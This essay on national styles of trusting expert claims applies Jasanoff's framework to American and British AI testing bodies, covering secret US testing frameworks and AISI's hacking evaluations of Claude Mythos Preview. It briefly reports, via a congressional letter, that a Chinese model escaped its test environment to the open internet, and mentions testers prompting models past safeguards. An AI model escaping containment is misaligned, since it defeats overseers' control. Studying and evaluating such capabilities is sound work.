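# National styles of accepting expert claims and the design of AI safety bodies

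## What civic epistemology means and how to look for it in an institution

Civic epistemology means the settled, publicly accepted ways in which a society tests expert claims before using them in collective decisions. Sheila Jasanoff, a professor of science and technology studies at Harvard, developed the idea in *Designs on Nature* (2005), a book about how the United States, Britain and Germany governed biotechnology. The idea has a new use now that several governments run bodies to test advanced AI systems and assess their risks. Almost nobody outside these bodies can check their findings, and each body has to convince a public that has its own ways of deciding whom to believe.

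### The same science, different decisions

The idea of civic epistemology grew out of a prediction that proved wrong. In the 1970s, many observers expected rich countries with similar economies to make similar decisions about pesticides, food additives and industrial chemicals, because their regulators would all rely on the same research. The decisions differed, and Jasanoff (2013), in *Epistemic Subsidiarity*, attributes this to politics. American regulators worked in a system where opponents openly fight over evidence. They scrutinised the science more closely, and in many cases acted earlier, than European regulators, who relied more on cooperation with organised interests.

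Two decades later the two sides had swapped places. Genetically modified (GM) crops spread through American farming with little dispute, while European publics resisted them. In 2003 the United States brought a case at the World Trade Organization against what its trade office called an "illegal, non-science based moratorium". The trade panel ruled in 2006 that the European Union had kept an unlawful moratorium from 1999 to 2003. A theory of bold Americans and cautious Europeans therefore doesn't fit the earlier chemicals case, or the differences within Europe. Jasanoff notes in *Trading Uncertainties* (2008) that British policy on cloning and embryo research was the most permissive in Europe, yet hostility to GM crops was higher in Britain than elsewhere on the continent. Germany was cautious about both.

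Other explanations are no better. European governments often supported GM imports and met resistance from their own citizens, which would be odd if Europe was protecting its farmers. Greater knowledge doesn't explain why Americans were calmer either, since surveys around 2000 found that most American consumers did not know how widely GM ingredients had entered their food.

Regulators in the United States, Britain and Germany started from different ideas of what the problem was. In the United States, leading molecular biologists presented genetic engineering as precise and predictable, so regulators judged each product rather than the technique. British regulators, with ecologists among their advisers, treated the process itself as a source of uncertainty. The German debate also covered the political danger that an alliance of science, industry and the state might abuse its power, and memories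 of past abuses strengthened that worry. The biology alone neither requires nor rules out any of these starting points.

Two institutions can reach the same decision but justify it differently, and civic epistemology concerns the justification. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) observes that, at the time of writing, women in the United States, Britain and Germany could all get an abortion in the early months of pregnancy, but on quite different grounds. American law treated abortion as a constitutional liberty, British law left the decision to two doctors, and German law allowed it after counselling, as an exception to a criminal prohibition.

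### Why agreement among scientists is not enough

Two slightly different definitions of civic epistemology are in use. Jasanoff's short note *Civic Epistemologies* starts from how the public expects the state's expertise and reasoning "to be produced, tested, and put to use in decisionmaking". The definition in the book, which Straßheim (2024) quotes in *Civic Epistemologies and comparative analysis*, starts from "institutionalized practices" for testing knowledge claims. A study of an institution should distinguish the two, because a founding statute, a list of appointments or a publication policy is good evidence of practices but weaker evidence of what the public expects. A government can build something its public does not accept, just as the British public rejected GM crops despite the government's firm support for them.

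Legitimacy here means that the public accepts that a body has the right to have its findings relied on. This is separate from whether the findings are correct.

Expert claims often lack legitimacy even when they are correct or the people best placed to judge them agree. Jasanoff (2011) explains why in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*. Scientists reach agreement through instruments, measurements and conventions that they have learned to trust over years of argument. Outsiders cannot repeat that work, so they can only judge the people and institutions that speak for it. They may accept a claim on faith from speakers they trust, even while contrary claims circulate, but agreement among experts will not persuade them much if they distrust the speakers. The signs of trustworthiness vary from place to place, so a manner that persuades one audience can make another suspect a charlatan. For example, the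 United Nations climate panel's reports met very different receptions in the three countries, even though the panel had authors from all of them.

People can also trust a false claim. During the "mad cow" epidemic of the 1980s and 1990s, British officials assured the public that the cattle disease BSE posed no threat to humans. They were wrong, and experts lost so much credibility that the government set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000.

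### The six dimensions

*Designs on Nature* compares the three countries along six dimensions. In the table below, the American and British entries follow Davies's adaptation of the book in *Locating the 'culture wars' in laboratory animal research* (2021). The German column is a paraphrase based on Jasanoff's later papers and Straßheim's account of the book.

| Dimension | United States | Britain | Germany |
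| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style of public knowledge-making | Pluralist, interest-based | Embodied, service-based | Negotiated among organised interests |
| Basis of accountability | Distrust; legal | Trust; relational | Trust in offices and the law that defines them |
| Demonstration | Sociotechnical experiments | Empirical science | Reasoning that others can retrace |
| Objectivity | Formal, numerical, reasoned | Consultative, negotiated | Inclusion of every relevant viewpoint |
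| Accepted expertise | Professional skills | Experience | Qualifications backed by an institution |
| Visibility of expert bodies | Transparent | Variable | Low, once the body exists |

The first two rows describe who supplies knowledge and why anyone should believe them. In the United States, interested parties bring their own evidence and attack each other's, as they would in court. People assume that everyone has an interest in the outcome, so they rely for protection on procedures such as rights to comment, rules of evidence and lawsuits. In the British column, "embodied" means that knowledge is tied to a person with a record of public service, and "relational" means that trust depends on that person's standing. German advisers draw their authority more from the office they hold. Straßheim connects this to the *Rechtsstaat*, a state that has exceptional authority but must act within its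 own laws.

"Sociotechnical experiments" is the most obscure entry. Davies illustrates it with the study of animal behaviour, which in America grew out of controlled experiments on captive animals and in Britain and the rest of Europe relied more on watching animals in the field. The German counterpart is captured by the word *nachvollziehbar*, which means that a reader should be able to follow each step of the reasoning and reach the same conclusion. Jasanoff remarks that American administrative law has no such concept, because its procedures aim to find the truth.

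The American and German entries on objectivity are close to opposites. American procedure tries to strip out interests until what remains is a "view from nowhere", a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. German procedure reaches objectivity, in the book's words, "by resolutely embracing views from everywhere". Britain relies on common sense, on facts that any reasonable person could in principle see. The differences have practical effects. In Davies's account, Americans look for formal statistical evidence before agreeing to larger cages for laboratory animals, whereas Europeans can treat "animal integrity" as a proper subject for debate and decision even though nobody knows how to measure it.

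The British entry for visibility combines two findings. Straßheim stresses that British officials must let the public witness the validity of their science, while Davies finds that much British deliberation over animal research, including licensing, stays closed. These findings are compatible if the public sees the facts and the person who vouches for them, but not the meeting. In Germany, once the law has fixed a committee's rules, the committee works largely out of sight, and even the person who vouches for the facts may be obscure.

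### The three bodies of expertise

Six dimensions are a lot to apply to one organisation, and Jasanoff (2005) offers a shorter scheme in *Judgment Under Siege*. She argues that expert advice depends on the credibility of three "bodies": the body of knowledge, the person of the expert, and the advisory body in which experts sit. *Epistemic Subsidiarity* describes what makes each one credible in each country.

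| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body of knowledge | Formally grounded knowledge ("sound science") | Empirically demonstrated facts (common knowledge) | Collectively reasoned knowledge (public knowledge) |
| Person of the expert | Most technically qualified scientists | Experienced "safe hands" | Authorised institutional representatives |
| Advisory body | Pluralistic, interested, but fairly balanced | Members capable of discerning the public good | Representative and inclusive of all relevant views |

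In the American column, "sound science" is knowledge that has passed formal checks such as peer review and that appears free of politics. An expert's standing in the profession matters more than their record of public service. Committee members may have interests of their own, but federal law requires that those interests balance. Credibility depends mostly on the knowledge itself. The drawback is that any trace of interest can discredit a finding, and Jasanoff writes that charges of political capture erupt in America "with a regularity unheard of in other modern democracies".

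In Britain, trust in expert advice depends heavily on the person giving it. The facts should be ones that a sensible observer could confirm, and the people who present them should be "safe hands" with a record of public service. Committee members may come from particular specialties or interests, but the state relies above all on their judgement of what is good for the public. For example, the philosopher Mary Warnock led her committee to a consensus on embryo research, which laid the groundwork for Britain's 1990 law. The weakness of this approach is that a small circle of excellent people can share a blind spot, as happened with BSE. The government estimated the cost of BSE to the public sector at £3.7 billion.

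In Germany, expert claims gain credibility through committees. A committee is meant to represent in miniature the part of society with a stake in the question, and legislation often specifies who sits on it. Each expert acts almost as an ambassador for a field or organisation, and the committee's conclusions are credible because the whole group reasoned its way to them. But a committee that is supposed to contain every legitimate viewpoint has no obvious reason to listen to outsiders, so citizens whose views were overlooked have no way to contribute.

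Jasanoff does not treat any of the three countries as a model. In her view, each attends to one body and neglects the others, and none makes experts systematically accountable to the wider public.

### The linear model and the case against it

Official descriptions of scientific advice tend to leave all this out. They follow the linear model, in which science first establishes the facts and politics then decides, with a clear line between the two. An influential version is the US National Research Council's 1983 report on risk, the "Red Book", which separated risk assessment (how dangerous is this substance?) from risk management (what should be done about it, given the costs and other factors?).

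Jasanoff's objection begins with risk assessment itself. American regulators in the 1970s wanted to know which chemicals caused cancer in people. To estimate human risk from animal tests, they had to make assumptions, and they chose cautious ones: that no dose was safe, that risk fell in a straight line from high doses to low ones, and that humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive species tested. Industry called these assumptions scientifically untenable. But regulators had to assume something, and choosing an assumption meant deciding whether it would be worse to miss a carcinogen or to restrict a harmless product. The Red Book's own background studies found value judgements in risk assessment. The report therefore left assessment with the separate regulatory agencies rather than with the single expert body that industry wanted, though it still described assessment as purely technical.

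The description outlasted the practice, and it could be put to political use. In 2003 the White House budget office proposed to supervise outside peer review of regulatory science, which would have covered an estimated 200 or more draft documents a year. The stated aim was quality, but the plan would also have moved ultimate control over the review from the agencies to the White House. About two-thirds of the 187 written responses were critical. The office narrowed the plan in 2004 but kept its central assumption that review by "peers" is a neutral check on an autonomous science.

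The history of chemicals and GM crops also counts against the linear model. Regulators with the same research disagreed about the risks, whereas if assessment were purely scientific, they should have disagreed only about what to do. This evidence isn't conclusive, because regulators might have asked different questions of the same studies, but choosing the question is the kind of thing Jasanoff has in mind.

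National differences in how people accept expert claims don't change the facts. The British officials who said that BSE could not harm people were wrong by any country's standards. The argument supports only the claim that when the evidence doesn't settle a question, somebody has to choose, and the public has reason to care who chooses and how. Jasanoff goes further and argues that legitimate national ways of making such choices deserve protection from needless harmonisation, a principle she calls epistemic subsidiarity.

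### Four questions for an AI safety body

An AI safety body is any public or state-backed organisation that tests advanced AI or assesses its risks. Some run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Their staff might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or use prompts to try to get past its safeguards. Other bodies do no testing and write reports on existing evidence. Both kinds make claims, for example that a certain model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. Officials, companies and the public then have to decide whether to rely on those claims.

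Jasanoff's comparisons deal with chemicals, biotechnology and climate, so applying them to AI safety bodies is an inference, though she has encouraged such extensions. The STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, a report on a seminar she gave at that British research centre, records her suggestion that the concept could be used to compare the inquiries that followed the 9/11 attacks, BSE and the Bhopal gas disaster. Model evaluation also resembles the cancer case because it involves choices that data alone cannot settle: which tasks stand in for the danger, how hard testers should try to draw an ability out, and what score should cause alarm.

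Four questions bring the theory down to things one can look up.

1. **Whose word counts?** Look at who leads and staffs the body, who appointed them, and whether they are there for their technical standing, their record of service or the organisation they represent.
2. **How does the body show that a claim is true?** It might publish a score with its method, stage a demonstration, or set out an argument that a mixed group has accepted.
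3. **Who ends a dispute?** If a developer says that a test was unfair, somebody eventually has the last word.
4. **What can the public see?** Membership, methods, results, dissent and minutes are all separate things, and a body can publish some and withhold the rest.

Neither table covers the third question. The answer comes from Jasanoff's climate work, which looks at closure, the point at which a dispute over evidence ends for practical purposes, and at the institution that brings it about. In the United States that institution is typically an expert advisory committee, a regulatory agency or, as a last resort, a court. British disputes tend to end when a trusted person or official inquiry has examined the facts and announced a conclusion. German disputes end when an inclusive group has reached a common position, often in a parliamentary inquiry commission made up of politicians and scientists.

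The tables have no column for the European Union or China either, so the theory gives us questions to ask about those two but no predictions. It does suggest what to expect from the other three, as long as we treat a national style as a tendency in institutions. At the seminar, Jasanoff stressed that she was not trying to label the countries, and she left open how to deal with variation within a state.

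The theory therefore predicts that an American AI body would rely on measurement. It would produce numerical results, publish its methods, employ staff with strong technical credentials, and face public attacks on its findings from companies and critics. Disputes that the experts cannot settle would tend to move to agencies and courts. Accusations that industry or a political party has captured the body would be normal, and would not show that the American style had broken down. Secret tests whose results outsiders must take on trust would count against the theory.

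In Britain, a body that fits the national style would be built around people the government already trusts, and its access to companies would depend on good relations at least as much as on legal powers. It would favour concrete demonstrations that a minister or journalist can understand, and it would publish its findings more readily than its deliberations. If something went wrong, the likely response would be an inquiry into whether the people in charge had acted properly. A body that relied entirely on formal scores and had leaders with no public standing would fit this style poorly.

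In Germany, we would expect a commission with a legal or parliamentary mandate and seats for the parties, industry, unions, consumer groups and relevant sciences. It would produce a long, reasoned report, and the dispute would end once the members agreed on the text. The public would see who sat on the commission and what it concluded, but little of its deliberations. A small technical office that decided alone would be only a weak counterexample, because some German advisory bodies already have no members but scientists. *Evidence-Based Policymaking in Times of Acute Crisis* (2022), which compares Germany, Switzerland and Italy, describes such bodies alongside others that include ministries and interest groups. A better test is where Germans take a question about AI once it has become politically contested.

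## United States: from published measurements to classified tests

If Jasanoff's account of American public reasoning carries over to AI, the government's testing body should produce numbers, publish its methods and face open attacks on its findings. Until the spring of 2026, the main American body came close to fitting that description. This small office in a measurement laboratory posted assessments of named models on a public website. By the end of the year it had largely stopped posting them, and the government had set up a separate, classified process for testing how well AI models can hack.

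### A laboratory that measures but does not regulate

The office belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials and publishes technical standards. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mission towards standards and cooperation with industry. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, shortly after President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found that some agencies were still using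 "AI" in December. Most of the events below happened while the office was called CAISI.

CAISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. It relies on voluntary agreements, including early ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that these early agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. But they did not cover some leading developers and had no provision for informing the public about the testing, so officials could decide to stop publishing.

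The lack of power is also an advantage in a country where people assume that whoever produces a finding wants something from it. When one agency both measures a danger and restricts products, opponents can say that it chose the measurement to justify the restriction. NIST does not restrict products, and it built its reputation on work such as clocks and reference materials, where few people suspect it of taking sides. A score from NIST can therefore pass as a plain fact about a model. Few federal offices come closer to the "view from nowhere" that Jasanoff describes.

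Car safety is an example of the full American arrangement. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the federal highway safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and then sets national standards. CAISI's job covered only the first two steps, and only for companies that agreed to take part.

Keeping measurement separate from decisions follows the linear model and has the same weakness. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test released in October 2026. CAISI developed it with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and private firms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which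 typically answered half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67% correctly. The models often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question's possible misuse was. They also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. How alarming that second result is depends on how much legitimate chemistry one is willing to obstruct, which the test can't determine.

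### The turn in May and June 2026

CAISI's leadership was unstable before its publications stopped. In April, Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the director's job four days after starting it. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would submit new models to CAISI before release. Government scientists would look for cyberattack vulnerabilities, military misuse and other national security problems. The department then deleted the announcement without explanation. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which retells a Reuters story, visitors first got an error message and were later sent to CAISI's general website. The testing may have continued, but the public lost the official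 description of what the companies had agreed to.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), followed on 2 June. It gives most of the new work to security agencies and the Treasury.

| Body | Role under the order |
| --- | --- |
| Treasury | Designs the tests and the voluntary framework jointly with the NSA and CISA; forms a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
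| National Security Agency (NSA) | Shares the design work; its director decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Shares the design work; helps direct the cyber defence of civilian federal systems |
| National Cyber Director (White House) | Consulted on the tests, the framework and the NSA director's decision |
| NIST | Consulted on the tests and the framework, through the Commerce Secretary |

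Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking, and a model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". Developers and the government together choose these partners, which are outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

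NIST has a small role, and the order doesn't name it among the bodies that the NSA director must consult about the threshold. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, and that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

The Congressional Research Service found several gaps in the order, which doesn't define a covered frontier model, provides no new money, and lets developers decline to take part. Its briefing also mentions that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which a company would presumably consider when deciding whether to volunteer.

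A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's reporting, says that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction and that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

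The evidence for the instruction comes from press reports citing unnamed sources, not from a published directive. The reports are consistent with the Associated Press's later finding, in November, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The halt was not total, since a joint assessment of a Chinese model by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute came out in July.

### The unpublished framework

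The order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework, and on 3 August the White House said it was finished. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also wouldn't identify who had seen it.

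The framework's text was still unpublished in September, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for its release. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) also objects on commercial grounds that large companies had read the rules in a preview that largely left out open-source developers.

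Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. Its complaint, as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. This is the plaintiff's account, and the government maintains that participation is voluntary.

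The first batch of records ran to 132 pages, and Marcus (2026) found nearly all of the useful content blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In September the two sides agreed on what the government would look for, but on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

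Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarizes the government's letter and its index of withheld records, gives the fullest account of that refusal. The government withheld all 60 pages in full: the seven-page framework, dated 31 July; a draft executive order from May, which it offered as the document covering the framework's legal authority; and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners. Its grounds vary by record and include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those grounds by 6 November.

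### Who was in charge by the end of the year

The Associated Press report of 8 November describes CAISI as a body with little independence left. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared it would let politics or deference to the industry alter the findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts", which is close to the American ideal in Jasanoff's scheme. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

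More senior figures had meanwhile taken over the subject. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members. Their influence comes from their offices and their closeness to the president, not from scientific standing.

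The administration had also chosen to rely on the companies themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes a voluntary pact announced on 29 September and the vice president's stated preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". As of the Associated Press report, his administration had not said how it would monitor what they did.

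Measurement in the older style also continued. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate programme, opened in July, that grades models on data NIST keeps to itself. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) lists the programme's first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. On 24 November the agency published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) invites public comments until 22 February. The government therefore still discusses in public how to measure a danger, but it has mostly stopped publishing its judgements of how dangerous particular models are.

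### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep parts of this work secret. A realistic hacking test may involve unfixed weaknesses in real software, so publishing it could help attackers. They could also learn from a result published too early which model is worth stealing or misusing. The Wall Street Journal reported that the pause on publication came amid worries that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could assist cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. Other officials worried that government access to unreleased models would attract foreign spies. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about storing sensitive model details in federal systems.

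Secrecy can also make a measurement better. Once a test circulates widely, developers' models may learn its questions, and the score is no longer a good measure of what they can do. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave this reason for withholding DualChem's data. Even a body that publishes everything else therefore has to keep some of its questions secret, and outsiders have to trust it about the questions they can't see.

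These arguments support withholding test questions, unpatched vulnerabilities and some results, at least for a time. They are weaker reasons to withhold the legal basis for the process or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The government says the partners' identities come from confidential customer lists, which is a reason to hide names but not criteria. Outsiders cannot tell whether the seven-page framework contains details that would help an attacker or is mostly procedure.

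The theory may also not have been meant for a case like this. Jasanoff's examples of American openness come mostly from the regulation of chemicals, crops and medicine. The United States has always kept military and intelligence work secret, and AI testing may have moved from the open tradition to the secret one. But the models are commercial products with millions of users, and American critics still judge the tests by the standards they apply to regulators.

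### Objections from Congress, researchers and the states

Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June, less than three weeks after the reported halt. He accepted much of the security case and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His argument was mostly about competition. He wrote that open findings help American researchers, and that CAISI had warned businesses away from unsafe products through its reports on Chinese models.

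Democratic representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce secretary in August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked the department to justify three actions reported in the press: the removal of two CAISI directors, the deletion of documents about testing agreements and the blocking of CAISI's reports. He also pointed out that, under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. The two letter writers belong to different parties and emphasize different things, but both treat publishing government test results as normal and expect officials to explain when results are not published. The views of two politicians are weak evidence of what the wider public expects.

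The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a more technical objection, that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The order is less clear than this suggests. Three departments design the benchmark together, and the text could mean that the director sets only the threshold. On either reading, nobody outside the government checks the work.

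The proposed remedy would keep the tests classified. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure facilities and qualified staff. They could act as outside assessors, while cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres don't depend on AI developers for money, so they would have no stake in the outcome. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The solution is very American because it tries to restore trust by separating the people who measure from the people who decide. It would also add time to a process that gives the government at most 30 days with a model.

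State legislatures have put duties on the companies instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the news site The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

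These laws can force companies to disclose some of what they know, but they don't make the government's own tests public. The audits may matter more in the long run. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a separate proposal, objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies select. A mandatory audit meets this objection only if the auditor doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

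### Which ways of settling a dispute are left

American disputes over evidence typically end in an expert committee, an agency or a court. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had asked one such committee, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for a report on AI risks. The report might shape policy, but it is a poor way to settle a disagreement about one model's test results in the weeks before its release.

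Open rulemaking is mostly unavailable. A federal agency that wants to bind companies normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to the important ones. A voluntary framework doesn't formally bind anyone, so the administration could finish it without those steps. The public can comment on NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift, but not on where the NSA sets its threshold or how the government picks trusted partners.

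In the older disputes over chemicals, a company or campaign group could ask a judge whether an agency had good enough evidence for its decision. Protect Democracy can still go to court, but its case is about the narrower question of whether the public may read the records at all. Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security secrets, and the order gives an aggrieved developer no new right to sue. If the group wins, the framework may become public, and people could then debate its contents.

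Rival experts are in the best position of the three. They don't need CAISI's permission to examine the models they can obtain. Khanna's letter cites outside researchers who reported in August that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. But independent testers usually see an unreleased American model only if its developer lets them, and they can't rerun a classified benchmark. If they think the government has misjudged a model's hacking ability, they can publish their own numbers, but the NSA director still makes the final decision on the threshold.

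## United Kingdom: trusted insiders who test and report

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) kept publishing test results through 2026, while its American counterpart mostly stopped. Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the next government renamed it in February 2025. It has a much larger budget than the American centre but no more power over companies. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to hand it over, though the institute decides what to tell the public about the model.

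### A research team inside government

The AI Security Institute's website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. The department's name may be out of date, because *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee, places the AI minister in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

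The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. It may get more money from the latest Budget, which set aside £500 million for cyber defence, protecting public services and testing advanced AI, though that sum covers far more than AISI.

The institute tests leading models before and after release. It can test public models without the developer's cooperation, but needs that cooperation to see a model before release. Early access was a problem from the start. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models. The committee's chair wanted the next government to name the companies that withheld models, according to WiredGov. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative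 Strategy for AI Right* says the department then reportedly planned a bill to make companies' safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run day to day. In November 2026 Britain still had no law on the safety of the most capable models, known as frontier AI.

The weakness of relying on goodwill became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026)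 notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

Washington soon dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. In Jasanoff's account, British accountability rests on relationships. During the interruption, the companies' relationship with their own government mattered more than their relationship with Britain, and British ministers had no legal means of insisting on the tests.

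### Whose word counts

If AISI follows the British pattern, its leaders should be "safe hands" with a record of public service. Adam Beaumont, interim director in mid-2026, fits this description well, having been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But most of his senior colleagues had made their names outside government. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor, and the chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

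Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became AISI's chief technology officer. She was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she both helped run the tests and advised on how to respond to the results. In September 2026 she stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) describes her record and includes thanks from two ministers, but mentions no competition or selection panel. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

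AISI therefore extends the British idea of experience to include experience inside AI companies. The government gives these specialists public standing by hiring them, and they present the work as service. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes them as people who have "answered the call". The arrangement makes sense because few people outside the companies know how to test these models. But it also recreates the kind of small circle of excellent people that failed over BSE, and this circle has ties to the industry it tests.

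MPs have already objected to one such tie at another public body. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a state agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter to the AI minister.

### One evaluation, step by step

In April 2026 AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had described as too powerful for general release. Such a warning is also good advertising, so someone outside Anthropic needed to check it. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that AISI had early access and could compare the model with older ones because it had run the same kinds of test since 2023.

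The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. The first is a set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The figure is an average over five runs, each using up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

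A real attack strings many such skills together, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so it would probably have done better with a higher limit.

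The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later AISI tested a newer version, and Shah (2026) reported the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

| Simulation | First version, April | Newer version, May |
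| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
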